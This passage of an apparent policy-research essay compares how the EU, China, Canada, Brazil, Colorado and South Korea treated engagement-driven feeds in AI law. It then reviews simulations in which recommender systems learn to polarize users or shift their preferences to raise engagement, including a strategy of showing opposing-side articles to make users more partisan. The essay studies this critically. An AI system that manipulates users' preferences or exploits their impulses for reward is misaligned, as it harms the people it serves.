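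The word "recommender" is broad, which may explain the press release. An official looking for a familiar example of harmless AI could easily have thought of product suggestions in an online shop. Stray and colleagues warned in 2022 that no single set of measures would suit all recommenders, and that regulators would have to be both precise and general. But this breadth cannot explain why negotiators removed Parliament's entry, because that entry covered only the largest social media platforms.

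### How lawmakers pictured harm

Lawmakers may have pictured AI harm as a bad decision about a particular person, such as a refused loan. The final Annex III supports this. Of the 24 listed uses that Smuha and Yeung set out in *The European Union's AI Act*, about 20 assess, sort or identify individuals, by a rough count. The clearest exceptions are safety systems for infrastructure and software meant to influence elections, which Parliament added. A feed doesn't fit this picture well because it involves thousands of tiny choices for each user rather than a single decision that the person can appeal.

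Yeung was a member of the Commission's expert group, and Smuha was its coordinator. They recall that in June 2019 the group recommended a risk-based approach covering "both individual and societal risks". In their account, the Commission largely overlooked the group's advice on protecting democracy and the rule of law in its White Paper the following year. The Commission had therefore been advised to consider society-wide harm, but such harm did not become a basis for the high-risk list.

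Lawmakers may also have thought of manipulation as deliberate. According to Smuha and Yeung, the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy allegedly used personal data to manipulate voters, played an important role in turning public anxiety into demands for regulation. Kaminski and Selbst trace almost all of the Act's bans to particular news stories, such as those about social scoring in China and about Clearview AI, which collected photographs from the internet for facial recognition. In each of these stories, an identifiable organisation acted intentionally. In April 2021 there was no equally famous story about a feed harming people by accident, because the internal research on Instagram and teenage girls became public only that autumn.

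A third possibility is that the Act was modeled on a kind of law that doesn't suit social media feeds. According to Kaminski and Selbst, its core is EU product safety law, the system used for toys and lifts. Under that system, a maker shows that its product meets essential safety requirements, attaches a "CE" mark and may then sell it throughout the EU. National authorities check products already on the market. The Act also assumes that one company develops an AI system and another uses it for a particular purpose. A social media company builds its feed, runs it and keeps changing it, so there is no finished product to hand over.

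Yet product safety law also covers products that cause harm while working as designed, such as a toy that injures children during normal play. The AI Act likewise requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks that arise when a system is used for its intended purpose. This duty would have suited engagement-based feeds well. The product model helps explain how the Act treats the systems on its high-risk list, but not why feeds aren't on the list.

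### Lobbying and missing evidence

Industry had influence from the beginning. Smuha and Yeung report that about half of the Commission's 52 experts represented industry, which was warning that regulation would stifle innovation. After the December 2023 deal, the trade union researcher Aida Ponce Del Castillo argued in Social Europe's *The AI Act* that the Commission and the Council had always wanted to restrict the AI sector as little as possible.

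A general preference for light rules would explain why the list of high-risk uses was short, but not why lawmakers included credit scoring and recruitment software and left out feeds, since banks and employers have lobbyists too. The expert group's recommendations also suggest that industry's influence was limited, because half the group came from industry and it still called for new legal safeguards. The removal of Parliament's entry on recommenders in 2023 is better evidence for lobbying. CCIA Europe had asked for that removal, although it also asked for the election entry to be removed and failed.

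The last explanation is that the evidence of harm was too unsettled to justify strict duties. The Commission admitted in 2021 that solid evidence of harm from AI generally was scarce. But lawmakers did not apply a consistent standard of proof. If the bans grew out of news stories, as Kaminski and Selbst argue, lawmakers prohibited some practices without first measuring their harm. Doubt about feeds may have made it easier to leave them out, but doubt alone was not enough to keep a system off the list.

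### What to expect elsewhere

Each explanation implies something about other countries.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it is generally true |
|---|---|
| Platform law was to handle feeds | Governments without such a law put feeds in their AI rules |
| Harm pictured as a decision about a person | AI laws about decisions omit feeds, with or without a platform law |
| Manipulation pictured as intentional | Rules cover deliberate influence but not side effects |
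| Copied product safety law | Laws with other origins are more likely to cover feeds |
| "Recommender" is too broad | Drafters who use a narrower term keep feeds in |
| Industry resisted | Feeds drop out where companies have influence and stay in where they do not |
| Evidence was unsettled | Governments with the same evidence make similar choices |

The comparison can only be rough. It covers just six cases, and they are not independent, since later drafters had read the EU's proposal. The laws also differ for constitutional and political reasons unrelated to feeds.

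### China and Canada

In China, four agencies led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued rules on algorithmic recommendation that took effect on 1 March 2022. China regulated recommenders before it wrote rules for chatbots, and it still has no general AI law like the EU's. Article 8 of the recommendation rules forbids algorithmic models that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively, and requires companies to review their models, data and results regularly. Companies must also let users turn off personalised recommendations. Regulators must grade services by criteria that include the number of users and how far the service intervenes in their behaviour.

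The rules cover social media, search results, shop suggestions and software that assigns orders to delivery drivers. To deal with this variety, the agencies added specific duties toward children, workers and shoppers. Regulators can therefore define "recommender" broadly without assigning the same risk to every system it covers.

China also had other laws that covered part of the problem. Its revised law on the protection of minors, in force since June 2021, already prohibited online products that induce addiction in children. This overlap did not stop the agencies from regulating recommenders.

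The Chinese case is weaker evidence on the other explanations. The rules require services to promote "mainstream values", and the government wanted to control information as well as protect users. The rules also followed a crackdown on technology companies that included a fine of about $2.8 billion for Alibaba in April 2021. Companies were in a poor position to resist, which fits the lobbying explanation, but a government that wants to control what people see also needs less proof that a feed is harmful.

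China also did not prohibit optimizing for engagement. A company can maximize watch time as long as officials do not consider the result addictive. The maximum fine for breaking Article 8 is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is trivial for a large platform. The authorities can also order the platform to suspend updates.

Canada's government proposed its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, leaving "high-impact" systems to be defined later. In March 2023 the government published a companion document that gave content recommendation as an example of AI that can influence people's behaviour and emotions on a large scale, with possible effects on their mental and physical health. That November the responsible minister proposed seven classes of high-impact systems. One covered AI that moderates content on online platforms or decides how prominently to present it. Others covered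 decisions about employment and access to services.

Canada's position was nearly the opposite of the one in the Commission's press release, published a month later. The two governments had access to much the same research, so the evidence alone cannot have settled the question. The Canadian bill also defined harm mostly in terms of individuals, including psychological harm, so its drafters did not need a theory of society-wide risk to include feeds.

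Canada had no equivalent of the Digital Services Act at the time, which fits the idea that AI law covers feeds when no platform law exists. But its government had been promising a law on online harms since 2021 and introduced a bill in February 2024. That bill and the AI bill were both before Parliament for nearly a year. The online harms bill focused on seven kinds of harmful content, such as terrorist material and the sexual exploitation of children, so it would have left much of the effect of ranking for the AI law to address.

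Both bills lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and Parliament never voted on the entry for feeds. The Canadian case therefore shows that a government was willing to propose the entry, but not whether it would have survived lobbying.

### Brazil's deleted entry

Brazil resembles the EU most closely. The Senate's draft AI law, bill 2338 of 2023, had risk categories much like the AI Act's. Until December 2024, its high-risk list included systems for curating, spreading, recommending and automatically distributing content, according to Núcleo's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024). A committee deleted this entry on 5 December, and the full Senate approved the bill five days later.

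Unlike the EU negotiators, the Brazilian committee publicly explained its decision. In its transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), Senator Eduardo Gomes, who was responsible for the text, accepted amendments from three senators to delete the entry because, he said, its wording was "excessively generic" and this imprecision could harm important sectors and free expression. He did not argue that recommenders were safe or that the evidence against them was weak.

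The complaint about wording resembles the argument that "recommender" is too broad. Gomes could have addressed it by narrowing the entry, but he rejected two amendments to keep or change it. He also rejected a proposal to list systems that distribute or amplify content on a large scale, where the service is accessible to children or affects their rights. That proposal was not especially narrow, since children can access most large platforms. His reason for rejecting it, however, was that the bill already protected minors by banning AI made to produce or spread child sexual abuse material, though that ban addresses a different problem from feeds that keep teenagers awake.

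Two further changes would make it harder for feeds to return to the high-risk list. Regulators could still add new high-risk uses, but the committee removed risks to the integrity of information, free expression, democracy and political pluralism from the criteria for doing so. Gomes also accepted an amendment that became Article 77. The version proposed in Rogério's *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* (2024) would allow only "specific legislation" to regulate AI that moderates or recommends content, where this could affect free expression. Núcleo's *In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material* (2024), an early account, reported that Gomes had rejected the amendment, but according to the transcript he accepted it.

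Brazil had no such law. The government had tried and failed in 2023 and 2024 to pass its "Fake News Bill" on social media, according to the law firm Covington's *Brazil's Digital Policy Update* (2025). The Brazilian Senate thus left feeds to another law just after the bill for that law had failed. In the EU, the same argument referred to a real proposal and later to a law in force. The Brazilian case shows that lawmakers may use the argument even when there is no law or active proposal to leave feeds to.

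Lobbying fits the Brazilian case well. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* attributes the deletion to pressure from the technology industry. Núcleo reports that companies lobbied through associations and law firms, and that people in and around the Senate considered it common knowledge that companies drafted amendments for senators. The Senate refused to give Núcleo's reporters the visitor lists for the committee's final meetings, so outsiders can't check how much contact there was.

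But industry did not get everything it wanted. Gomes rejected several proposals from the National Confederation of Industry, and the bill kept a duty to pay copyright holders that technology companies opposed. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* describes a large campaign by artists on copyright. Companies may have won on feeds because the public campaign against them on that issue was weaker. Politics may also explain the outcome, since opposition senators feared that the rules would lead to censorship, and Rogério was a prominent defender of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Many opposition senators might have voted the same way without any lobbying.

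Events in 2025 suggest that industry's influence also depends on a bill's subject. Human Rights Watch's *Brazil One Step Away from Protecting Children Online* (2025) reports that Congress passed a law protecting children online despite fierce opposition from technology companies, though the companies weakened parts of it. According to MercoPress (2025), the law requires platforms to take "reasonable" measures against children's exposure to violence, harassment and the promotion of gambling, among other things. Brazil thus had a partial platform law nine months after the Senate removed feeds from the AI bill.

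The AI bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies in November 2026, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). The Chamber can amend it, so the Senate's deletion is not final, but public debate has shifted to other issues. At a debate reported in Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026), the main concerns were journalism and copyright. The Chamber has also approved a bill on large platforms, which is now before the Senate. Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, describes it as an effort to increase competition and stop platforms from favouring their own products, and it does not address what feeds maximize.

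### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's AI law, passed in May 2024, defines a high-risk system as one that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making it. These decisions concern education, employment, lending, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance and legal services. An ordinary feed falls outside the definition because showing someone a video is not one of these decisions. Kaminski and Selbst describe the statute as primarily an antidiscrimination law.

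Colorado's lawmakers left feeds out of their AI law even though no other law covered them. The state had no equivalent of the Digital Services Act, and a separate 2024 state law required social media companies to show young users information about the effects of social media but did not regulate ranking. Colorado's lawmakers also did not copy European product safety law. Both facts support the explanation that a law written around decisions about individuals will miss feeds. American free-speech law may have been another reason, since platforms can challenge rules on how they rank posts as restrictions on expression.

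South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its list of "high-impact" AI includes areas with physical dangers (energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices and transport) and decisions about people (hiring, loan assessments, public services and the evaluation of school pupils). Feeds are not on the list, though the government can add areas by decree.

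South Korea had laws on online services but no close equivalent of the EU's requirement that large platforms assess the risks of their feeds. Its communications regulator had published voluntary principles for media recommendation in 2021, so officials knew that recommenders could cause problems for users. Lawmakers still left recommenders off the statutory list.

| Place | Feeds in the AI or algorithm rules? | Platform law at the time | What happened |
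|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Parliament listed the largest; negotiators removed them | Proposed in 2020, in force from 2022 | AI Act in force since 2024 |
| China | Yes, as a main target | Several laws, including one on children | In force since 2022 |
| Canada | Proposed in 2023 | Promised, then proposed in 2024 | Both bills lapsed in 2025 |
| Brazil | In the draft until December 2024 | None; a bill had just failed | Before the Chamber in November 2026 |
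| Colorado | No | No comparable law | Passed in 2024, start postponed |
| South Korea | No | No close equivalent | In force since January 2026 |

### Which explanations survive

The platform-law explanation remains the best account of what the Commission did in 2021, because the Commission gave that reason in writing, but it fails as a general rule. Colorado, South Korea and the Brazilian Senate left feeds out without having a comparable platform law, while China regulated them despite having related laws. Canada's government wanted to cover them in both of its bills. EU lawmakers might therefore have left feeds off the list even without the Digital Services Act.

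The idea that AI causes harm through decisions about individuals fits Colorado, South Korea and most of Annex III. It probably explains why so many first drafts left out feeds, but not what happened once someone proposed adding them. Parliament, Canada's government and Brazil's drafters all saw that a list of decisions could also include feeds, and from then on the outcome depended on whether the entry had enough support.

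The best evidence that lawmakers thought of manipulation as intentional is that they kept Parliament's entry for election software but dropped its entry for feeds. But the main feed is worth far more to a social media company than political persuasion software, so companies had more reason to fight the entry for feeds. The outcome therefore also supports the explanation that company opposition kept feeds off the list.

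Product safety law explains little about the omission, since Colorado also left feeds out of its law, which has quite different origins. The breadth of the word "recommender" could still explain the Commission's press release, but it doesn't explain the omission, because China regulated recommenders under a broad definition and the European Parliament's entry was dropped despite its narrow one.

Missing evidence cannot explain why governments' decisions differed, because they drew on much the same research. It may still have weakened the case for listing feeds. Parliament's entry would have been harder to reject if its supporters could have cited a measured number of injuries. However, neither Gomes's explanation in Brazil nor the Commission's 2021 case for relying on the Digital Services Act rests on a finding that feeds are safe.

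It is unclear whether lobbying, overlap with the Digital Services Act or ordinary bargaining led to the removal in 2023. Industry's main argument was the overlap, so a negotiator persuaded by lobbyists would have given the same reason as one who had reached that view alone. The negotiators' working papers might resolve this, for instance if they showed that the governments had rejected the entry before the industry letters arrived. In Brazil, an entry for feeds was dropped without a platform law in place, which makes overlap look less essential but does not prove that lobbying decided the result in Brussels.

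### Did policymakers see the wrong objective?

Commission officials knew that an AI system's objective can be misspecified and that the design of recommenders can create risk, but they did not combine the two ideas. Their 2021 example of a misspecified objective was a robot that maximizes its work rate. Four months earlier, the same department, DG CONNECT, had named recommender design as a source of risk. It prepared both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, so ignorance of feeds is unlikely to explain the low-risk label.

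The final law did not combine them either. Smuha and Yeung observe that most of its requirements for high-risk systems concern whether a system works as its provider says. Lawmakers replaced the draft's "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" in the definition of AI, but no provision requires anyone to ask whether an ordinary feed's objective is good.

Governments that addressed feeds mostly described the harm and not its cause. China prohibited inducing addiction, and Canada's government worried about influence on behaviour, but neither identified the choice of what to maximize as the underlying problem. Rules against particular harms are easier to enforce, because an inspector can look for compulsive use without deciding what a feed ought to maximize. But they work only for harms that officials already know about. If a platform stops causing one recognised harm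 but continues to maximize watch time, its feed may keep people watching in another harmful way, and regulators will have to discover that harm before they can act.

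## What theory and simulation predict about preference shaping

A rule against addictive feeds does not address the possibility that a feed gradually changes what its users want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known argument for this possibility in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that software that maximizes clicks can get more of them by changing people's preferences than by just showing them what they already like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." When someone's clicks are easier to predict, the software can show them more of what they will click on.

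### Russell's premises

The argument depends on three premises:

1. **A long planning horizon.** The software gets credit for clicks that come well after a recommendation, not only for the next one.
2. **Changeable preferences.** What people see now affects what they will want later, in a way the software can learn from data.
3. **No cost for changing them.** The objective counts engagement and nothing else, so a change in the user is free.

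Russell's conclusion that feeds push people towards political extremes also assumes that people with extreme views are easier to predict. This is plausible, but someone who watches only gardening videos is predictable too, so a feed might push people towards narrow tastes of any kind. Extreme posts may also attract immediate clicks, in which case a feed would promote them even if it were not optimizing for long-term engagement.

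Russell has stated the claim with varying confidence. His book lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that theory and simulations suggest recommenders learn to manipulate users. He said the European Parliament's vote to list feeds as high-risk reflected this concern "among others", but Parliament's recital does not mention lasting changes in what people want.

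For the claim about manipulation, he cited a simulation study he had co-written, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The paper is more cautious than he was, and says that nobody has yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage from *Human Compatible* and raises two objections. The first is that today's software probably could not learn such a strategy, because the gain would be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. The second is that a new YouTube channel can make someone's clicks more predictable by giving them information, without changing their preferences.

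### When it pays to change the user

An invented model shows how the premises work together. A feed can show general or niche videos. Each general video yields 0.6 units of engagement and leaves the user unchanged. The first niche video yields 0.5, but each showing raises the next one's yield by a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so the second yields 0.55 and the third 0.595. Over n showings, the niche videos yield a total of n − 5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

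| Videos shown | Total if all are general | Total if all are niche |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| 6 | 3.60 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.74 |

A one-step optimizer, which considers only the next video, always shows this user general videos. A system that plans ten steps ahead shows only niche videos. The first three get less engagement than general videos would, but the later ones more than make up for it. Niche videos produce more total engagement when the system plans at least six steps ahead. Both systems maximize engagement, but only the one that plans ahead has an incentive to change the user.

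The result also depends on the other two premises. If the user's interest stayed at 0.5, ten niche videos would yield 5.0 and no planning horizon would favour them. If the objective included a fixed penalty of more than 0.74 for changing the user, general videos would score higher over ten steps.

The model can also be used to test the forum's objection about noise. If the yields are click probabilities, a company would need roughly 1,600 users in each of two groups to detect a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 after one showing, on the usual statistical assumptions. It would need about 157,000 in each to detect a rise of half a percentage point. A very large platform has enough users for either test, so noise alone would not hide a small average effect. The software would still have to connect a video shown today with clicks weeks later, which is harder.

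The model does not determine whether the user is worse off, because it fits a person who comes to love chess and one who comes to love gambling equally well.

### How a short-sighted system can pick up the incentive

Since planning creates the incentive, a company might try to remove it by building a system that ignores the future. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this works. They call an incentive "hidden" if a system would not learn to act on it, even though doing so would improve its score.

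In one test, a simple learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

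The researchers then added a second layer of training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score better and so were less likely to be replaced. Cooperation is harmless in itself, but in this test it stands for any action that sacrifices reward now to make the future easier, as showing niche videos does in the invented model.

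Even without the second layer, another standard method, Q-learning, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. Its current and previous choices were usually the same, so its estimates mixed up their effects.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Its software predicts which article a user will click on and puts an article in the top position. Seeing an article there makes the user more interested in articles of that type. Users become more likely to return if the top article interests them and less likely if it does not.

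The second layer of training made predictions more accurate, but it also made the site's users and their interests change faster, and made the interests change more overall. At the same accuracy, systems with the second layer caused larger changes than those without it if they predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, and smaller changes below that level. The researchers built the changes in users into the simulation, so the result shows only that the training method can amplify such changes.

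The news site became more predictable because individual users' interests changed and because some types of user left. Users leaving is not preference shaping, so a platform whose audience has become more extreme may only have driven moderates away.

As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners among copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not well on the simulated news site.

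### A strategy of polarizing users

The news-site software only predicted clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. By the paper's definition, such a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it would sometimes choose differently in a world where its recommendations could not affect the user's later preferences. The definition is precise, but nobody can observe that other world for a real feed. The paper also uses "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, so its "user tampering" covers more than preference shaping.

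In their simulation, a recommender suggests 30 political articles to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on left-wing articles 40% of the time, and on centrist and right-wing articles 10% of the time each. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more partisan, up to a limit of 75%. This rule is based on research into social media users but greatly simplifies it.

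The recommender learned a strategy with three phases for left-wing users:

- It found out where the user stood, mostly in the first quarter of the session.
- It then showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on but which made them more left-wing.
- In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing articles to a user who now clicked on them more often.

The recommender did the reverse for right-wing users. It did not try to polarize centrists, because the simulation included no way to do so. It also used the strategy on users who were not part of its training.

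The first right-wing article shown to a strong left user reduces expected clicks by 0.3. Seven such articles reduce them by at least 2.1, so 15 later left-wing articles must each be at least 14 percentage points more likely to get a click to make up the loss. The 75% limit allows an increase of that size.

However, the commercial gain from tampering was small. A simple recommender that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one earned similar rewards. The authors find this concerning because the learning method kept arriving at the harmful strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company could give up such a strategy at little cost.

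One proposed remedy is to reward the recommender according to a model of the user's original interests, so that changing those interests doesn't increase its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that this would serve people badly if their interests changed for other reasons. Someone who became interested in politics through friends would keep getting a feed based on their old interests.

### Measuring a shift before launch

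Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies estimate how a new feed would change users before releasing it, and penalize unwanted changes in training. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on past records of what people saw and chose. It infers their preferences from their choices, using an assumed rule for how people choose.
2. Use the model to simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under a new feed.
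3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", changes that the designers are willing to trust.

The researchers tried two definitions of "safe" preferences. The first is the preferences users started with. The second is the preferences they would have developed if the feed had shown items at random, a change the researchers call a natural shift. They then asked how much the items users chose under the new feed would have been worth to the same people with safe preferences. If the value is much lower, the feed may have made people want things they would not otherwise have wanted.

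The test used simulated users who tend to adopt preferences that are easy to satisfy. Users with certain tastes were set to choose more consistently, which let a feed get more engagement from them. The penalized feeds maximized the sum of all three measures in the table instead of engagement alone.

| Feed | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
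| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon feed got the most engagement, from items that would have had negative value under users' original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, and engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls the loss slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. Compared with the one-step feed, the loss is only about 8%.

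In practice, a company can't see preferences directly and would have to rely on the model's estimates. For the unpenalized long-horizon feed, the three measures actually totaled 6.33, but the model estimated 8.91. It overrated the most manipulative feed, though it still ranked that feed below the penalized one.

### Who decides which changes are safe

In this study, the researchers chose both versions of "safe" and gave all three measures equal weight. They present these choices as preliminary and acknowledge that the method will penalize some harmless feeds.

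Both versions have problems. A comparison with initial preferences would count a person's discovery of opera as a suspicious change. A random feed isn't neutral either, because it reflects whatever people have uploaded. If most new uploads were gambling clips, a growing interest in gambling would count as natural. The ideal baseline would be the preferences people would develop if they knew all the available content and could choose freely, but nobody can collect such data.

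If a platform used the method today, it would probably make these choices itself, much as companies following the ISO standards largely decide which risks to accept. It could pick the comparison that made its feed look best. A regulator could prescribe the comparison instead, but it would then have an official view of how people's tastes should develop. Users could say in advance which changes they would welcome, such as more interest in exercise but not in betting. That would respect their autonomy better, though people cannot easily judge interests they have never had.

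These difficulties interfere more with judging a change in preferences than with measuring it. A company could publish how its feed shifts preferences compared with several alternatives and leave others to judge the result.

### What the simulations assume

Each simulation includes a rule for how people change, and the rules differ:

| Simulation | Built-in rule |
|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Seeing an article increases interest in that type |
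| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Seeing the other side's articles strengthens a user's own side |
| Carroll and colleagues | Users drift towards preferences that are easy to satisfy |

Under the first rule, showing a left-wing reader right-wing articles would make them more interested in right-wing articles, while under the second it would make them more attached to left-wing ones. Both effects may occur in different people, but a feed cannot rely on either without identifying which applies. People also get bored. If interest in niche videos fell with each showing, a feed optimized for long-term engagement would gain by offering variety.

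The simulations therefore show that certain software will exploit a weakness in users if it exists. They cannot show how common or strong that weakness is in real people, as the papers largely acknowledge. Later writers have been less careful. *ARTAI* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the societal risks of recommenders as "now well documented" and cites the simulation by Carroll and colleagues as one of three sources.

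ARTAI is a simulation tool for auditors working under the Digital Services Act. It creates artificial users, sometimes with only slightly different browsing histories, and records what a recommender shows them over time. An auditor might find, for example, that a small interest in dieting leads to a large amount of dieting content. The auditor can establish this exposure without assuming anything about how preferences change.

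### Exploiting impulses without changing preferences

A feed can also harm people whose preferences stay the same. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may be hoping the host takes it away, but a host who judges by what the guest eats will refill it.

In one model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user continues to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to stay. The platform wants to make users happy but can see only how long they stay.

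Four quantities determine the outcome:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
- **W** is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the considered self is still interested.
- **p** is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which the authors call its "moreishness".

A session has two parts. The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W in lost time. As long as the user finds the platform worth visiting, this gives:

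**session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

The table uses invented figures, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the feed | p | q | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 14 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |

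A company that measures only session length can't distinguish the second version from the third, though one makes the user worse off and the other better off. If the company can change only moreishness, maximizing engagement leads to the last version, where the user gains nothing overall. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit, so engagement rises steadily and then collapses.

Moreish content is not always bad. In another of the authors' examples, value rises with moreishness, and a moderately more moreish feed helps the user. The authors also treat the considered self's wishes as the person's real ones. This is a moral judgement as well as a simplification, since people are sometimes glad they followed an impulse.

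The model shows that engagement can be a misspecified objective even for a company that ignores profit. It needs neither planning nor any change in preferences. The difference affects what a company or regulator could do:

| | Exploiting impulses | Changing preferences |
|---|---|---|
| What the person wants | Stays the same | Changes |
| Likely view afterwards | Regret | Possibly approval |
| Whether a survey reveals it | Yes, if the person answers thoughtfully | Only if researchers also asked earlier |
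| After the feed stops | The effect should end quickly | The change may last |

Ranking by survey answers could therefore correct much of the first problem but miss the second. A man whose feed has made him passionate about betting may truthfully say that betting videos are worth his time. The AI Act's ban on manipulation has a similar gap.

Addiction can involve both impulse and changed preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues note that past use of an addictive substance changes how much a person gets from using it or going without it, an important feature that their model leaves out. A feed could exploit an impulse at first and later change what the person wants.

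### How far ahead real feeds plan

There seems to be no public count of platforms that use long-horizon reinforcement learning. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly use systems that rank items by the predicted chance of brief engagement. Such a system does not meet Russell's first premise. In 2022 Stray and colleagues, who included researchers from Meta, Google and Spotify, wrote that current recommenders "struggle with long-term outcomes".

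Some companies plan further ahead. *RecoMind* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with a one-step system in a test on 40 million users of a video streaming platform. Reinforcement learning increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number of viewings lasting at least ten seconds by 15.81%. It considered only rewards within the same session. A session can easily include more than six short videos, the point at which niche videos become the better choice in the invented model, but a change in taste would have to continue after the session to count as a lasting change in preferences.

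Other work has longer-term aims. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) concerns the "lifelong" value of a user's relationship with an author. *Impatient Bandits* describes efforts to optimize parts of Spotify's recommender for listening that develops over months. These efforts assume that recommendations satisfy people in the long run by helping them form regular habits with particular items, so a model forecasts how strong each habit will become.

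Spotify's approach comes close to Russell's first two premises, because the company looks months ahead and expects recommendations to change how people listen. But listening habits are behaviour, and people may form new ones to serve interests they already had.

Better results from planning don't prove that a system is changing users' tastes. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, whose tastes never change and who leave when they dislike a recommendation. The first type likes category A 95% of the time and B 79%. The second likes A 10% of the time and B 81%.

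A one-step system always recommends B, which satisfies 80% of people on the first try and produces about 4.0 successful recommendations per user. Always recommending A produces about 9.6 because, although most users of the second type leave at once, those of the first type stay for a long time. A system that plans ahead therefore more than doubles its successful recommendations per user by selecting its audience, without changing anyone's preferences.

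### Company tests as a second layer of training

A feed that ranks one item at a time may still be part of a longer process. Companies run A/B tests, which compare versions of a feed on separate groups of users, and keep the version with the better results. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that in a seven-day test on the video app Kwai in Brazil, the new version increased usage time by 0.37% and the number of users who returned after seven days by 0.19%.

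This process resembles the second layer of training in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. A version that happened to move users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy would have an advantage in the test, and the company might adopt it without knowing why it won. Automation could speed this up. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes software that proposes changes to a recommender, analyses the results of live tests and uses them to choose the next changes. In a short-video shopping service, the software raised the value of sales by 4.829%.

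The resemblance is only an inference and does not show that company tests have selected for preference shaping. The harmful behaviour in the simple experiments appeared mainly when the second layer compared large groups of learners, and a company usually compares fewer versions at a time. A week is also a short time for a lasting change in taste. An increase of 0.37% is about 13 seconds a day for someone who uses an app for an hour a day. Many such gains could add up over years of testing, but they could equally come from better recommendations.

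### Changing users without planning to

A one-step feed can also change people when neither it nor a company test has any incentive to do so. Suppose the user in the invented model sees three niche videos for some other reason, such as friends sending them. A fourth would now yield about 0.64, more than a general video. The one-step feed always shows the video the user is most likely to enjoy at that moment, so it switches to niche videos and never switches back. After ten more showings, the yield has reached 0.87.

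In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, too, the one-step feed moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon feed, though less strongly. The items it selected brought 5.71 units of engagement but would have been worth only 1.99 under users' initial preferences.

The incentive to change users therefore depends on Russell's first premise, but a feed can change users even if that premise is false. Making feeds short-sighted would not be enough to prevent preference shaping, and it could make other problems worse. The one-step feed has no incentive to give up a click today for something the user will still value next month. A feed that plans ahead could make that trade if its objective rewarded lasting value, but if the objective rewards only engagement, planning also creates an incentive to change what the user wants.

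## What experiments on feeds have found

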